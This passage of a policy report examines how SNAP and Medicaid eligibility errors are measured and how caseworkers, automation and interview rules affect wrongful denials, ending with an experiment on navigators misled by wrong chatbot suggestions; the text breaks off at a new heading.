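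The 17% figure is more useful for judging whether caseworkers correct mistakes, because it is the share of decisions that were still wrong when the state acted on them. Federal law reserves SNAP eligibility decisions for public employees, so in principle an eligibility worker either made or let through nearly all of these errors.

SNAP quality control samples only final actions, so reviewers would find 170 wrong denials whether workers had corrected 30 out of 200 or 830 out of 1,000. The official figures therefore show that workers miss some errors, but not what share they catch.

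### Eligible people whom CAPER misses

CAPER can also understate wrongful exclusion, because a state can follow the required procedure and still deny someone who qualifies. FRAC gives the example of an applicant who cannot reach a caseworker for the interview. It says the state would record a proper denial for "failure to complete interview" and leave the case out of the CAPER calculation.

USDA's breakdown suggests a slightly different explanation. Reviewers check notices of missed interviews, so at least some of these cases must be in the sample, but they seem to miss calls that the agency didn't answer. If the agency sent a correct notice on time, the denial can pass review whether the applicant forgot the interview or spent all morning on hold.

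Missouri had a case and procedural error rate (CAPER) of 22.22% in fiscal 2024, about half the national rate, even though many applicants there could not reach the interview line. The low rate may mean that the state documented its denials well, but it is not evidence that applicants could get an interview.

In the 1,000-case example, 555 cases passed the review. Suppose 300 of those were procedural denials and half of the households would have qualified if they had completed the missing step. That would add 150 eligible households to the 170 already assumed. The share of eligible households denied would rise from 7.8% to 13.8%, but the CAPER would stay at 44.5%. No official statistic gives the true proportion of procedurally denied households that would have qualified.

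Neither quality control sample includes people who give up before applying. People who are approved for too little are included, but their losses count towards the PER as underpayments.

### Who made the mistake

Quality control reviewers record a cause for payment errors. They distinguish households' failures to report information from agency mistakes, which include misapplied policy, data entry errors and computer programming errors. Feeding America (2026), a network of food banks, attributes agency mistakes to old technology, staff shortages, incomplete files and complicated rules.

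Assigning an error a single cause can leave out other causes. In Patrick Guyton's case in Tennessee, a worker failed to find an indicator because it was not in its usual place. A reviewer could reasonably call that a worker's error, but better software would have prevented it. The wrong pay entry in the earlier example could also be called a worker's error, but an automatic comparison with wage records could have flagged it.

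USDA's national breakdown of CAPER sorts errors by what went wrong, not by who or what caused them, so it gives no rate for wrongful denials caused by software. Comparing states' rates does not isolate the effect of software either, because states such as Georgia and South Dakota also differ in their caseloads, staffing and policies, any of which could affect their rates.

Random samples are also poor at finding rare faults. If a coding error affects one denial in 1,000, a sample of 700 denials has about an even chance of containing no affected case. In a large programme, the same error could wrongly deny thousands of people. Lawsuits like the one in Tennessee remain useful partly because lawyers can look for people in a small disability category that a statewide sample would barely include.

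### Medicaid's error measurement

Medicaid has a weaker counterpart to CAPER. The main federal review of Medicaid payments, Payment Error Rate Measurement, examines about a third of the states each year and estimates how much of their spending was improper. Reviewers check claims and the eligibility of the people Medicaid paid for. If a state wrongly denies someone, that person has no paid claims, so the error rate does not include the denial.

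Between those federal reviews, states must carry out their own studies under the Medicaid Eligibility Quality Control programme. These do include denials and terminations, with a minimum sample of 200 Medicaid cases. States report the results to the federal government and must correct the problems they find, but the studies do not produce a regular national rate like CAPER. The samples are also small, so a state that found 34 wrong decisions among 200 could conclude only that the true share was probably between about 12% and 22%.

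Medicaid agencies publish far more about the outcomes of renewals than about whether those outcomes were right. According to *A Closer Look at Nebraska*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, 88% of the Nebraskans who kept Medicaid in September 2025 had their coverage renewed automatically. The average for the previous six months was 69%. Among those who lost coverage, 53% did so for procedural reasons. These figures describe how the state processed people, and nobody had to re-investigate the cases to produce them.

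### Charging states for payment errors

Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, a state with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of its SNAP benefits. This requirement takes effect as early as October 2027, unless Congress passes the proposed two-year delay.

| State's PER | State's share of benefits | Annual cost if it issues $1 billion in benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
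| 6% to below 8% | 5% | $50 million |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% | $100 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $150 million |

A state whose rate rises from 5.9% to 6.0% goes from paying nothing to paying 5% of all its benefits, including those it issued correctly. APHSA counts ten states below the threshold in fiscal 2025 and 36 that may have to start paying in fiscal 2028. Another seven, with rates above 13.33%, get extra time. These counts include Washington, D.C., Guam and the Virgin Islands.

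The government argues that states have had too little reason to spend federal money carefully. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins called the fiscal 2025 results "further proof that state accountability is severely lacking in SNAP", and USDA described the charges as real consequences for states that mismanage taxpayers' money. The argument has some merit, because states decide who gets benefits, hire the staff and choose the software, while the federal government has paid for the benefits.

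Some of the states' responses could also help applicants. In APHSA's survey of 39 states, agencies reported investing in staff training, better technology and analysis of what causes errors, and some are testing AI to catch payment errors. A worker who learns to calculate income correctly will make fewer overpayments and fewer wrongful denials. Iowa HHS, in *Iowa's SNAP Error Rate Below 6%* (2026), credits the state's low rate to clearer policies, better training and improved case reviews.

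FRAC argues that the law nevertheless rewards denial. If an agency is unsure whether a household with irregular hours qualifies for $300 a month, wrongly approving it adds a $300 overpayment to the PER calculation, while wrongly denying it does not change the PER. The denial could raise the state's CAPER, but the state's share of benefit costs does not depend on that rate. FRAC notes that a state with a CAPER above the national average has to file a corrective action plan, but in 2018 Congress abolished the performance bonuses for states with low rates.

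According to FRAC, states worried about the PER are requiring more proof, no longer accepting some self-reported information, and approving households for shorter periods. These measures may well prevent overpayments, but they also give eligible people more chances to miss a step. CAPER may not count the resulting denial as an error if the agency followed its procedures.

A state can have a low PER without harming applicants. News From The States' *Idaho has second lowest error rate* reports that South Dakota and Idaho had the two lowest payment error rates for fiscal 2025. Both states also had low CAPERs the year before, but Iowa did not.

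| | PER, fiscal 2025 | CAPER, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | 2.47% | 7.07% |
| Idaho | 3.85% | 18.40% |
| Iowa | Below 6% | 45.70% |
| United States | 10.62% | 43.81% |

It is too early to measure the law's effect on denials. The fiscal 2024 CAPER predates it, and APHSA notes that the latest PER mostly reflects operations before the law took effect late in fiscal 2025. FRAC cites steep falls in participation, including a 50% drop in Arizona between January 2025 and February 2026. It attributes them to eligible people being denied or pushed away, but the same law also tightened the eligibility rules, and caseload counts don't show how many of the people no longer receiving benefits still qualify. FRAC's account of the incentive is convincing, but measuring how strongly states respond to it would require later denial data, preferably with a breakdown of inaccurate decisions.

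Four states told APHSA that they might have to pause or leave SNAP if they could not absorb the cost. If they did, eligible people would lose food assistance even though no worker or computer had made a mistake.

### How Nebraska checks Medicaid's new work requirement

The 2025 law also requires many adults on Medicaid to show that they work or have a reason not to. Nebraska was the first state to enforce this rule, applying it to new applicants from May 1, 2026, and to existing members whose renewals were due from July 31 (Nebraska DHHS, 2026). The rule covers about 70,000 people in the state's Medicaid expansion, which serves adults aged 19 to 64 with incomes up to 138% of the federal poverty level.

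People subject to the rule must complete 80 hours a month of work, study, volunteering or another approved activity. Nebraska Public Media's *As Medicaid work requirements go into effect Friday* reports that an income of at least $580 a month also counts. That equals 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. The income option lets the state settle many cases from earnings records without asking for proof of hours.

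The state checks its data first, according to Alliance Times-Herald's *Gov. Pillen, Dr. Oz Announce Nebraska is First in the Nation*. If the records show enough income or an exemption, the person does not have to prove anything more under the work rule. Otherwise, the state asks for information. The Washington Times (2026) reports that people who do not supply it within a month of being notified can be denied coverage or lose it.

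Some exemptions are easier to find in data than others. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Tracking Nebraska Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* describes one that can be established from an address alone. It applies automatically to people who have lived in Dawson County since February 2026, because unemployment there rose after a plant closed.

Illness is harder to establish. Nebraska recognises nearly 300 reasons for calling someone "medically frail", but PBS's *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test* reports that the state looks only at the primary diagnosis code on a medical claim. If a person with a qualifying illness sees a doctor about a cough, that code may not reveal the illness. The match can then miss the exemption even though the claim is accurate and the software works as designed. A caseworker could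 find the exemption by asking about the person's health.

The state also looks at different periods for applicants and members. *MEDICAID Expansion Work Requirements*, by the legal advocacy group Nebraska Appleseed, explains that applicants generally need qualifying activities in the month before they apply. Members can use any one month since their last renewal, usually a year earlier. A woman who lost her job in February and applied in May would need another activity or an exemption in April, or an exemption in May. A member with the same work history could pass at a July renewal based on her January earnings. From 2027, renewals will come every six months, so members will have fewer months to choose from.

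### What Nebraska's results show

NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) reports that the state's health department calls the rollout "very successful". A spokesperson cited state figures in which 86% of applicants subject to the rules either complied or fell under an exclusion, and 93% of current members stayed covered.

Through August, Nebraska had denied 557 applications and ended coverage for 533 members because of the Medicaid work reporting requirement, according to Nebraska Appleseed. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) found that 92% of the members who lost coverage and 84% of the denied applicants had failed to provide requested information. That is about 960 of the 1,090 people, so the state had found only a small minority ineligible for another reason.

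The state could end or refuse coverage without finding out whether a person was working or exempt, so those 960 procedural denials don't show how many people were wrongly excluded.

The state also reported that 4,434 applicants could not enrol for "any other reason". Georgetown could not tell whether that category included people who had trouble with paperwork. The 86% figure almost certainly excludes these 4,434 applicants. If they and the 557 denied applicants made up the remaining 14%, Nebraska would have had more than 35,000 affected applicants in four months, half as many as its expansion population. Many of the 4,434 may have earned too much or failed another ordinary eligibility rule, but the number of people the requirement has kept out will remain uncertain until the state explains the category.

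The figures suggest that automatic checks protect people when the state has suitable data. Among 2,449 members who kept coverage through work or another qualifying activity, 97% met the $580 income threshold. Georgetown cautions that the state may not have verified all of them from its own records. Of everyone who retained coverage, 61% were exempt, mostly because they were parents or medically frail.

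Early totals are small partly because the state checks existing members only when their renewals come due. At a loss rate of 7%, about 4,900 of Nebraska's 70,000 expansion members would lose coverage in a full round of renewals. CBS News reported a forecast of about 25,000. The first two months of renewals are weak evidence against that forecast, especially because checks are about to become more frequent.

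The percentages do not show how these decisions affect individuals such as Eli McCreary. He was 64 and had just been diagnosed with kidney cancer when a hospital told him he no longer had Medicaid. He also had diabetes and a chronic lung disease, and had left a substance use treatment programme in March. NPR reports that when he phoned a call centre, a representative told him he had not met the work requirement. He cancelled a CT scan and other tests.

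McCreary's conditions appear to fit the state's exemption for medical frailty. A representative who knew the exemptions could have asked about his health instead of repeating the reason for the termination. Nebraska Appleseed reports that the company managing his Medicaid plan eventually told him the problem would be resolved because he had turned 65, an age at which the work requirement no longer applies. By then, the lapse had delayed his care by more than two months.

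State employees have also given people wrong information about the rule. Nebraska Appleseed reports that a health department employee told a blind mother, whom it calls Jane, that she would lose Medicaid when her youngest child turned 14. The requirement did not apply to her because she was not in the expansion group. Her category did not appear on the online portal or any notice, and the first two workers she called could not confirm it. The third, an eligibility worker, could look it up. Jane had considered having a medically necessary port removed because she expected to lose coverage. She never did, so her case would not appear in any count of denials.

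Drew Gonshorowski, Nebraska's Medicaid director, plans to watch the number of appeals for signs of wrongful terminations. In Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026), he called appeals "the ultimate bellwether". A sudden rise would be a useful warning, but appeals could also stay low because people did not understand the notice, reapplied instead or gave up.

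Other states may see different results. *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) called Nebraska an exception because it was letting people declare their own compliance, a lenient policy that should reduce early losses. Of the 43 states subject to the mandate, 29 planned to accept such declarations, but the centre warned that federal policy would require verification. When Arkansas enforced its own work requirement in 2018, about 18,000 people lost Medicaid within months, before a federal judge stopped the policy in March 2019.

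Most states were due to begin the Medicaid work requirement in January 2027. *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026) reports that on November 13 the Trump administration gave them the option of waiting until July to drop people who do not meet the requirement. They have until December 11 to decide. Once the rule is in force, states will have to send the federal government data on enrolment, processing times, eligibility outcomes and compliance. Reporting these data does not require anyone to reopen a sample of denials and check whether the people were working or exempt.

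## What happened when human help was removed or varied

Nebraska's figures do not show how many of the people who lost coverage would have kept it with a caseworker's help. Finding out requires comparing similar people who received different amounts of help. Indiana unintentionally made such a comparison possible. In 2007 it began replacing local caseworkers with call centres and online forms, then stopped after reaching 59 of its 92 counties.

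### Indiana's remote system

Governor Mitch Daniels announced the change in 2006, complaining of errors, fraud and very poor service. That December, Indiana awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help process applications and renewals for SNAP, Medicaid and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays cash to low-income families with children. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to private call centres, but the state still made the final decisions on who was eligible.

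*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes how IBM's system changed casework. Previously, a local caseworker had a list of families, met them in person and guided them through the whole application. The new system put each task in a computerised queue, and clients spoke to a different operator every time they called. They also had to resubmit documents that the state held only on paper, because IBM required an electronic copy of every record.

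A backlog of about 11,000 documents had built up by December 2007, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 documents had gone missing. A single missing document could lead to a denial. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the notices did not tell clients what the mistake was. Call-centre workers sometimes recommended denials early to make their processing times look better. One woman missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She called to explain, but lost her benefits anyway.

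Some of these details come from Indiana's lawsuit against IBM, in which the state had an interest in blaming the contractor. Wu and Meyer analysed enrolment records, which do not depend on claims made in the lawsuit.

Indiana introduced the system in 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. The state halted the expansion in January 2009, ended the contract in December and moved eligibility decisions back to local offices.

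### Comparing counties over time

Wu and Meyer compared the change in enrolment in the automated counties with the change in the other counties, a method called difference-in-differences. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because the Great Recession was pushing up SNAP enrolment across the state. Comparing the two groups at a single moment would also be misleading because the automated counties were poorer and more rural.

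Suppose an automated county goes from 10,000 SNAP recipients to 10,200 in a year, while enrolment in the other counties grows by 20%. Without the new system, the county would presumably have reached 12,000. The estimated effect is therefore a 15% reduction, even though the caseload grew. In simplified notation, their model is:

log y(c,t) = μ(c) + λ(t) + β·D(c,t) + θ·X(c,t) + ε(c,t)

Here y is the number of recipients in county c in month t. μ accounts for lasting differences between counties, λ for whatever affected the whole state that month, and X for the size and make-up of the population. D is 1 once the county has IBM's system and 0 otherwise, so β estimates the system's effect. ε is the unexplained variation.

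The estimate is valid only if enrolment in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the IBM rollout. Nobody can observe that directly, but SNAP enrolment had moved in parallel for 18 years before the rollout, and unemployment followed similar paths in both groups afterwards. Wu and Meyer left out Marion and Lake, the two most populous counties, because they were too different from any automated county. Adding border counties in neighbouring states to the comparison barely changed the SNAP result.

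Wu and Meyer also checked programmes that IBM did not handle. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare hardly changed, but enrolment in Supplemental Security Income and subsidised school meals fell by 2% to 3%. They suggest that caseworkers had been telling clients about the latter two programmes. Alternatively, enrolment in the automated counties may have been drifting slightly downwards for unrelated reasons. A drift of that size could not explain the results for SNAP and TANF, but it could account for much of the smaller drop in Medicaid.

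### Why the programmes differed

| | TANF | SNAP | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on enrolment after one year | −24% | −15% | −4% |
| Average effect over three years | −19.0% | −10.1% | −2.8% |
| Effect six years after the rollout | None | −3%, not statistically significant | −2% |
| Usual time between renewals | 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 12 months |
| New enrollees still in the programme a year later | 30% | 52% | 76% |
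| Change in the share leaving each month, in percentage points | +1.05 | +0.74 | +0.04, not statistically significant |

The Medicaid estimates are the least certain. IBM's system arrived in groups of counties at once, so counties in the same group may have shared other influences. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the three-year results for SNAP and TANF remained statistically significant at the 10% level, but the Medicaid result did not.

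In all three programmes, the share of non-recipients who joined each month fell by between 0.03 and 0.05 percentage points. The programmes differed mainly in how many people left. TANF recipients had to renew every six months and report every change in income, so they had many chances to miss a call or lose a document. Most people on Medicaid had to renew only once a year.

TANF recipients are also poorer on average and might have found any new system harder to manage. To test this, Wu and Meyer followed people receiving all three benefits just before the rollout. Over three years, this group's TANF enrolment fell by 11.5% and SNAP enrolment by 4.2%, while Medicaid enrolment barely changed. These were the same people dealing with the same call centres, so the difference must have come mainly from the programmes.

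Renewal frequency may not be the only reason. TANF imposes work rules on adults, who also have more income to prove, and hospitals have a financial incentive to help uninsured patients enrol in Medicaid. Still, the finding is a warning for states as they move adults in the Medicaid expansion to six-month renewals. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) notes that states may also check data and review compliance with the work requirement between renewals, which would give people more points at which they could lose coverage.

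### Who stayed out and who dropped out

IBM's system affected different people at application and renewal. People who joined SNAP in the automated counties had 8.9% lower past incomes and a 6.7% higher disability rate than the comparison predicted, so the applicants missing from the programme were relatively well off. But the people who left SNAP were also needier than predicted, with 7.9% lower past incomes and a 5.1% higher disability rate.

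Wu and Meyer suggest that paperwork drives away two kinds of people. Some have little to gain and decide applying is not worth the trouble. Others need the benefit badly but struggle with forms and deadlines. The first kind is more common among new applicants, and the second among recipients who have to renew.

Some of the people who stayed out may not have qualified. Federal quality control data show that the share of SNAP cases with overpayments fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. The data cover the whole state, so they cannot link the fall to the automated counties, but the fall is a reason not to count the whole 15% as wrongful exclusion. The losses at renewal are more troubling because the system removed people who were, on average, in greater need.

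Four years after Indiana scrapped the system, Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2% below the comparison. Wu and Meyer do not establish why. Long stays on Medicaid could explain part of the gap, since people who failed to join might otherwise have stayed enrolled for years. But if 76% of enrollees stayed each year, only a third of the original group would remain after four years, and new enrollees should have closed much of the gap. Some people may have taken a denial to mean that they did not qualify and never tried again. TANF enrolment did recover, probably because lifetime limits meant that most 2007 recipients would have left by then anyway.

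### What the Indiana results can be blamed on

Indiana moved applications online and to the phone, took away people's regular caseworkers, handed work to a contractor and made clients resubmit documents, all at the same time. There were also backlogs and technical faults. No county experienced only one of these changes, so the 15% measures their combined effect.

SNAP enrolment in the automated counties began to catch up in about July 2009, when IBM agreed to a plan to fix its performance, months before the state ended the contract and restored more face-to-face help. Some of the damage therefore probably came from the backlogs and poorly run call centres, and a better-run remote system might have done less harm.

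The failures of automation in Indiana also differed from the software faults in Tennessee. Most of those that Wu and Meyer describe were in handling documents, answering calls and dividing up the work. Their data cannot show whether the system misapplied an eligibility rule, or whether the local caseworkers it replaced would have noticed.

### Same software, different caseworkers

Cook and East (2023), in *The Effect of Means-Tested Transfers on Work*, isolated the caseworker's role by studying an unnamed state where every SNAP applicant went through the same process but caseworkers were assigned to interviews by chance. Applicants called a statewide line when they were ready, and caseworkers took calls in the order they arrived. Caseworkers could not see anything about a case until they answered.

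The main sample covers 88,543 new applications from 2012 to 2016. For each one, Cook and East calculated how often the assigned caseworker approved other applicants, compared with colleagues who handled the same type of case at about the same time. If a caseworker approved 55% of other applicants when 52% would have been typical, the measure would be 3 percentage points. They left out the applicant's own case so that its outcome would not influence the measure used to predict it.

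The standard deviation among caseworkers on this measure was 3 percentage points. Reaching a caseworker who was one standard deviation higher raised an applicant's chance of approval by about 1 point, from a base of 52%. The effect was smaller than the 3-point difference probably because part of each caseworker's record is luck. Almost three years later, applicants who had reached a caseworker with a higher approval rate were still 0.3 points more likely to be receiving SNAP.

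Caseworkers had little room to be lenient about the rules, so differences in leniency are unlikely to explain this. After a call of about 20 minutes, they entered the applicant's information into software that determined eligibility. Editors checked about ten of each experienced caseworker's cases every month, and anyone whose accuracy fell below 90% could face extra coaching or discipline.

Cook and East instead attribute the higher approval rates to help with the application process. Of the applicants the state denied, 77% had not completed their application. Reaching a caseworker with a typically higher approval rate reduced the chance of an incomplete application by about 1 percentage point, roughly matching the increase in approvals. Interviews had no set script, so one caseworker might explain which pay stub was missing while another noted only that the proof was incomplete. The data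 cannot show whether caseworkers with higher approval rates helped applicants more or discouraged them less.

The small effect is a difference among experienced caseworkers, because Cook and East left out new caseworkers and those with few cases. Every applicant in the sample had someone to talk to, so the study does not estimate how much it matters to have a caseworker at all.

Cook and East also did not observe which approvals and denials were correct, so their study cannot show whether caseworkers caught wrong decisions. Someone who helps an applicant find a missing bank statement prevents a procedural denial, but may never check the software's calculation for mistakes.

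### Changing when the interview takes place

Two California studies tested the interview requirement. In San Francisco, people renewing SNAP had to complete an interview during the last month of their approval period. The agency assigned first appointments at random, some early in the month and others in the last week, and Homonoff and Somerville (2021) used this variation in *Program Recertification Costs*. People who missed a late appointment had little time to arrange another.

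Later appointments reduced successful renewals by 22%, which would not have happened if the only people who failed to renew were those who no longer qualified. Most people who lost SNAP this way soon returned, but a quarter stayed off for more than a year. In an earlier version of the paper, Homonoff and Somerville estimated the average loss at $600 in benefits over the following year. The people who lost benefits because of a late appointment were as needy as the average participant, so the deadline was a poor way to identify those who could manage without help.

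Los Angeles County usually chose the time of a new applicant's interview and notified them by post. A caseworker called up to three times, and applicants who missed the calls had to contact a call centre to reschedule. In late 2018 and early 2019, the county denied a third of the studied online applications because the applicant missed the interview, and only 6.5% because the applicant was ineligible.

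Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, ran a randomised trial of more flexible interview scheduling with nearly 65,000 applications between October 2020 and May 2021. All applicants received an ordinary appointment, and three-quarters also received a phone number they could ring at their convenience to complete the interview with a caseworker straight away.

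| | Ordinary appointment only | Also given the phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Rang the interview line | Under 0.5% | 53% |
| Approved within 5 days | 14% | About 28% |
| Approved within 30 days | 49% | 55% |

Approvals within 30 days rose by 6.2 percentage points, or about 13% of the original rate. The gap narrowed as people in the comparison group reapplied or resolved pending cases. After five months, applicants who had received the number were 2.2 points more likely to have been on SNAP at some point. Much of the early gain therefore came from people getting benefits sooner than they otherwise would have, but a month without food assistance can matter a great deal to a household with almost no savings.

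The county did not relax its eligibility rules, and everyone still needed an interview. Approvals rose only among people who appeared eligible from the information on their applications, so the new phone line probably did not work by letting ineligible people through. Callers waited an average of 2.5 minutes, and a similar line with long waits might help much less.

*Making SNAP Interviews More Flexible Increases Take-up*, written by members of the research teams, reports very consistent results from a second randomised trial in Boulder, Colorado.

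A Medicaid trial in Wisconsin had a smaller effect. *Navigating Medicaid* (Myerson, Espeseth and Dague, 2025) found that a phone call after a postcard or text message raised renewals by 1 percentage point overall, 2 points among children and 4 among tribal members. The calls were recordings that reminded people to renew and told them how to get free help from a navigator, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Outreach and Assistance from Navigators on Medicaid Renewals*. The trial measured the combined effect of the reminder and the offer of help, so the gain may not have come from the navigators. More than 20% of the addresses or phone numbers were potentially wrong, which limits how much any outreach can do.

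### When automation removes the paperwork

In these studies, people lost benefits mainly because something went wrong with a step they had to complete. A caseworker can help with the step, and software can sometimes make it unnecessary, as when a state renews Medicaid coverage automatically without sending a form.

In April 2023, states resumed the Medicaid renewals they had paused during the pandemic. *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes* (Tolbert and Corallo, 2024) counts more than 56 million people who kept their coverage and more than 25 million who lost it. States automatically renewed 61% of those who kept coverage. Of those who lost it, 69% did so for procedural reasons.

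States' automatic renewal rates ranged from 90% or more in Arizona, North Carolina and Rhode Island to 11% or less in Pennsylvania and Texas. Texas ended coverage for more than half of the people it reviewed, compared with 12% in North Carolina. But North Carolina also expanded Medicaid during this period, so more people qualified. Pennsylvania also had a low automatic renewal rate, yet it was not among the five states that removed more than half of their enrollees.

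The share of coverage losses that were procedural can also be misleading. The number of people who lost coverage this way is a much better measure of the harm. *Medicaid "Unwinding" Data Show Persistent Delays for Families*, by the advocacy group Cover Texas Now, reports that Texas removed more than 1.2 million people for procedural reasons and 600,000 whom it had found ineligible. About two-thirds of the losses were therefore procedural, close to the national share, even though Texas ranked last in automatic renewals.

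CLASP's *What We Do and Don’t Know from the Medicaid Unwinding Data* warns that a state with more automatic renewals may even have higher procedural disenrolment. The choice of measure can produce this result, as an invented example shows. Two states each review 1,000 people, of whom 800 are eligible. In both states, a quarter of the eligible people and half of the ineligible people who receive a form fail to return it.

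| | Few automatic renewals | Many automatic renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed automatically | 200 | 600 |
| Sent a form | 800 | 400 |
| Eligible people who lose coverage | 150 | 50 |
| Ineligible people who do not return the form | 100 | 100 |
| Procedural terminations, as a share of everyone reviewed | 25% | 15% |
| Procedural terminations, as a share of people sent a form | 31% | 38% |

The state with more automatic renewals does worse on the last measure because a larger share of the people it sends forms to are ineligible. But it wrongly removes 100 fewer people, without any help from caseworkers.

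Changes within states offer better evidence than comparisons between them. KFF's *How Did Medicaid Renewal Outcomes Change During the Unwinding?* reports that most states raised their automatic renewal rates during this period and that procedural disenrolment also fell in most states, although it rose in some. Herd and colleagues (2025) compared four states that received help from the U.S. Digital Service, a federal technology team, with states that did not. The help went to California, New York, South Carolina and Wisconsin. Gerald R. Ford School of Public Policy's *Automatic Medicaid renewals increase coverage, reduce procedural denials, and administrative burden* (2025) summarises the results:

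| | Estimated change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Automatic renewals | +21.6 |
| All renewals | +7.7 |
| Procedural denials | −8.3 |

Automatic renewals rose by nearly three times as much as renewals overall, presumably because many of the people the software now renewed would otherwise have kept their coverage by returning their forms. The study adjusted for state policies and trends, but the four states did not receive the help at random. One of the study's authors, Luke Farrell, had worked on the federal team, which is a reason for some caution about an otherwise strong result.

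Caseworkers still take part in some automatic renewals. In Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *2025 Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment and Renewal Policies Survey* (2025), 29 states reported that their systems completed more than half of these renewals without a caseworker. In other states, workers may still do much of the checking, even if they never contact the enrollee. Better software can also give workers more time for the cases that need it. Code for America, a civic technology nonprofit, estimates that partial automation and other changes in Minnesota cut the time workers spent on a Medicaid renewal from 70 minutes to 11, according to StateScoop.

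Automation can also exclude people by itself if the code is wrong, as happened with the household-level renewal checks in 2023. In *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements*, Farrell describes other faults the federal team encountered, including a calculation that multiplied quarterly income by 12 to get an annual figure. Someone who earned $6,000 in three months would appear to earn $72,000 a year instead of $24,000.

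To find such faults, the team traced where people dropped out of the automatic process and reviewed the coded rules with policy officials, technical staff and contractors. It also asked eligibility workers which errors they had to override by hand, which suggests that some workers had noticed problems and were correcting them one case at a time. But Farrell does not report how many errors workers caught or missed, and none of the studies of Indiana, caseworker assignment or interviews measured this either. Those studies provide strong evidence that human help keeps eligible people enrolled, but the help they examined was guiding people through the process rather than catching software errors.

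## Experiments on whether caseworkers notice wrong advice

To measure how often caseworkers catch mistakes, researchers have to know which cases contain one. In an experiment, they can plant the errors themselves and compare people who saw a wrong answer with similar people who did not. The clients are usually invented so that the planted errors don't hurt anyone.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to everyday SNAP work. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits between May and July 2025. All were navigators, not eligibility workers, and they had about four years of experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules.

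Thirty-one participants, chosen at random, worked alone. The other 94 saw a suggestion with every question, and its text appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers decided in advance how many suggestions would be wrong, from none to 21, so the simulated chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%. The results therefore do not depend on how good the chatbots of 2025 were.

### How the researchers built the test

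Gosciak and colleagues drew the topics from SNAP quality control data for 2017 to 2022, choosing the most common errors that reviewers had blamed on the agency. These included leaving out income that the agency knew about, failing to apply deductions, and converting pay wrongly into a monthly amount, as in the earlier example of the mother paid every two weeks.

GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, drafted questions about each kind of error. Experts who had worked as SNAP quality control auditors in two states then revised the wording, and at least two of them confirmed each answer. This produced 770 questions about CalFresh, California's SNAP program. The test used 89 of them, arranged in four overlapping sets of 45.

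Each question came with a short client profile listing age, gender, citizenship, disability status and employment. In one question, the client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The deduction is valid for an older client who receives Social Security, but not for a younger one without a legally recognised disability. To answer correctly, the navigator has to apply a rule to a fact in the profile, much as a worker does with a case file.

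The wrong suggestions were real mistakes by language models. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it answered the questions repeatedly, and the experts and researchers picked the most helpful correct reply and the most plausible wrong one. They got a wrong reply for only 35 of the 89 questions. These 35 were harder than average for people too.

The suggestions did not quote the policy manual. The researchers also asked participants not to use Google, another chatbot or any other outside help.

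### What correct and wrong suggestions did

The navigators who worked alone answered 49% of the questions correctly, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from random guessing. The score is low partly because the questions cover mistakes that trained eligibility workers make, and participants said that only about half of the questions resembled situations they met in their daily work.

| Accuracy of the chatbot | Navigators | Their average accuracy |
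|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 76% |

On average, even a poor chatbot helped. But these averages combine answers given after correct suggestions with those given after wrong ones. To separate the two, Gosciak and colleagues compared results on the 35 questions that had appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some participants. They sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard by how well the unaided navigators had done.

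| | Questions | No suggestion | After a correct suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

A wrong suggestion cut accuracy on these questions by about half, to slightly below random guessing. Accuracy fell most on the easy questions, from 75% to about 30%. Gosciak and colleagues describe this as a reduction of about two-thirds, but it was 60% for all participants and 70% for the 79 who passed an attention check.

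Three-quarters of the unaided navigators answered the easy questions correctly, so ignorance of the rules cannot explain the drop among those who saw a wrong suggestion. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so a similar share of those who saw a wrong suggestion would presumably have answered correctly without it. The suggestion must therefore have led at least 45 in every 100 of them to give a wrong answer when they would otherwise have given the right one. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own knowledge or other evidence contradicts it.

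Only four questions counted as easy, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain. The pattern was the same on the three questions that every participant answered, where accuracy was 58% without a suggestion, 82% after a correct one and 25% after a wrong one.

Navigators also struggled with the four questions whose answers depended on the client's circumstances. The unaided group got 33% of these answers right. A correct suggestion raised this to 68%, while a wrong one lowered it to 7%. Several of the Tennessee cases also depended on how a rule applied to a person's history, including one about whether a man belonged in the Pickle or the Disabled Adult Child category.

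### Navigators could not judge the chatbot

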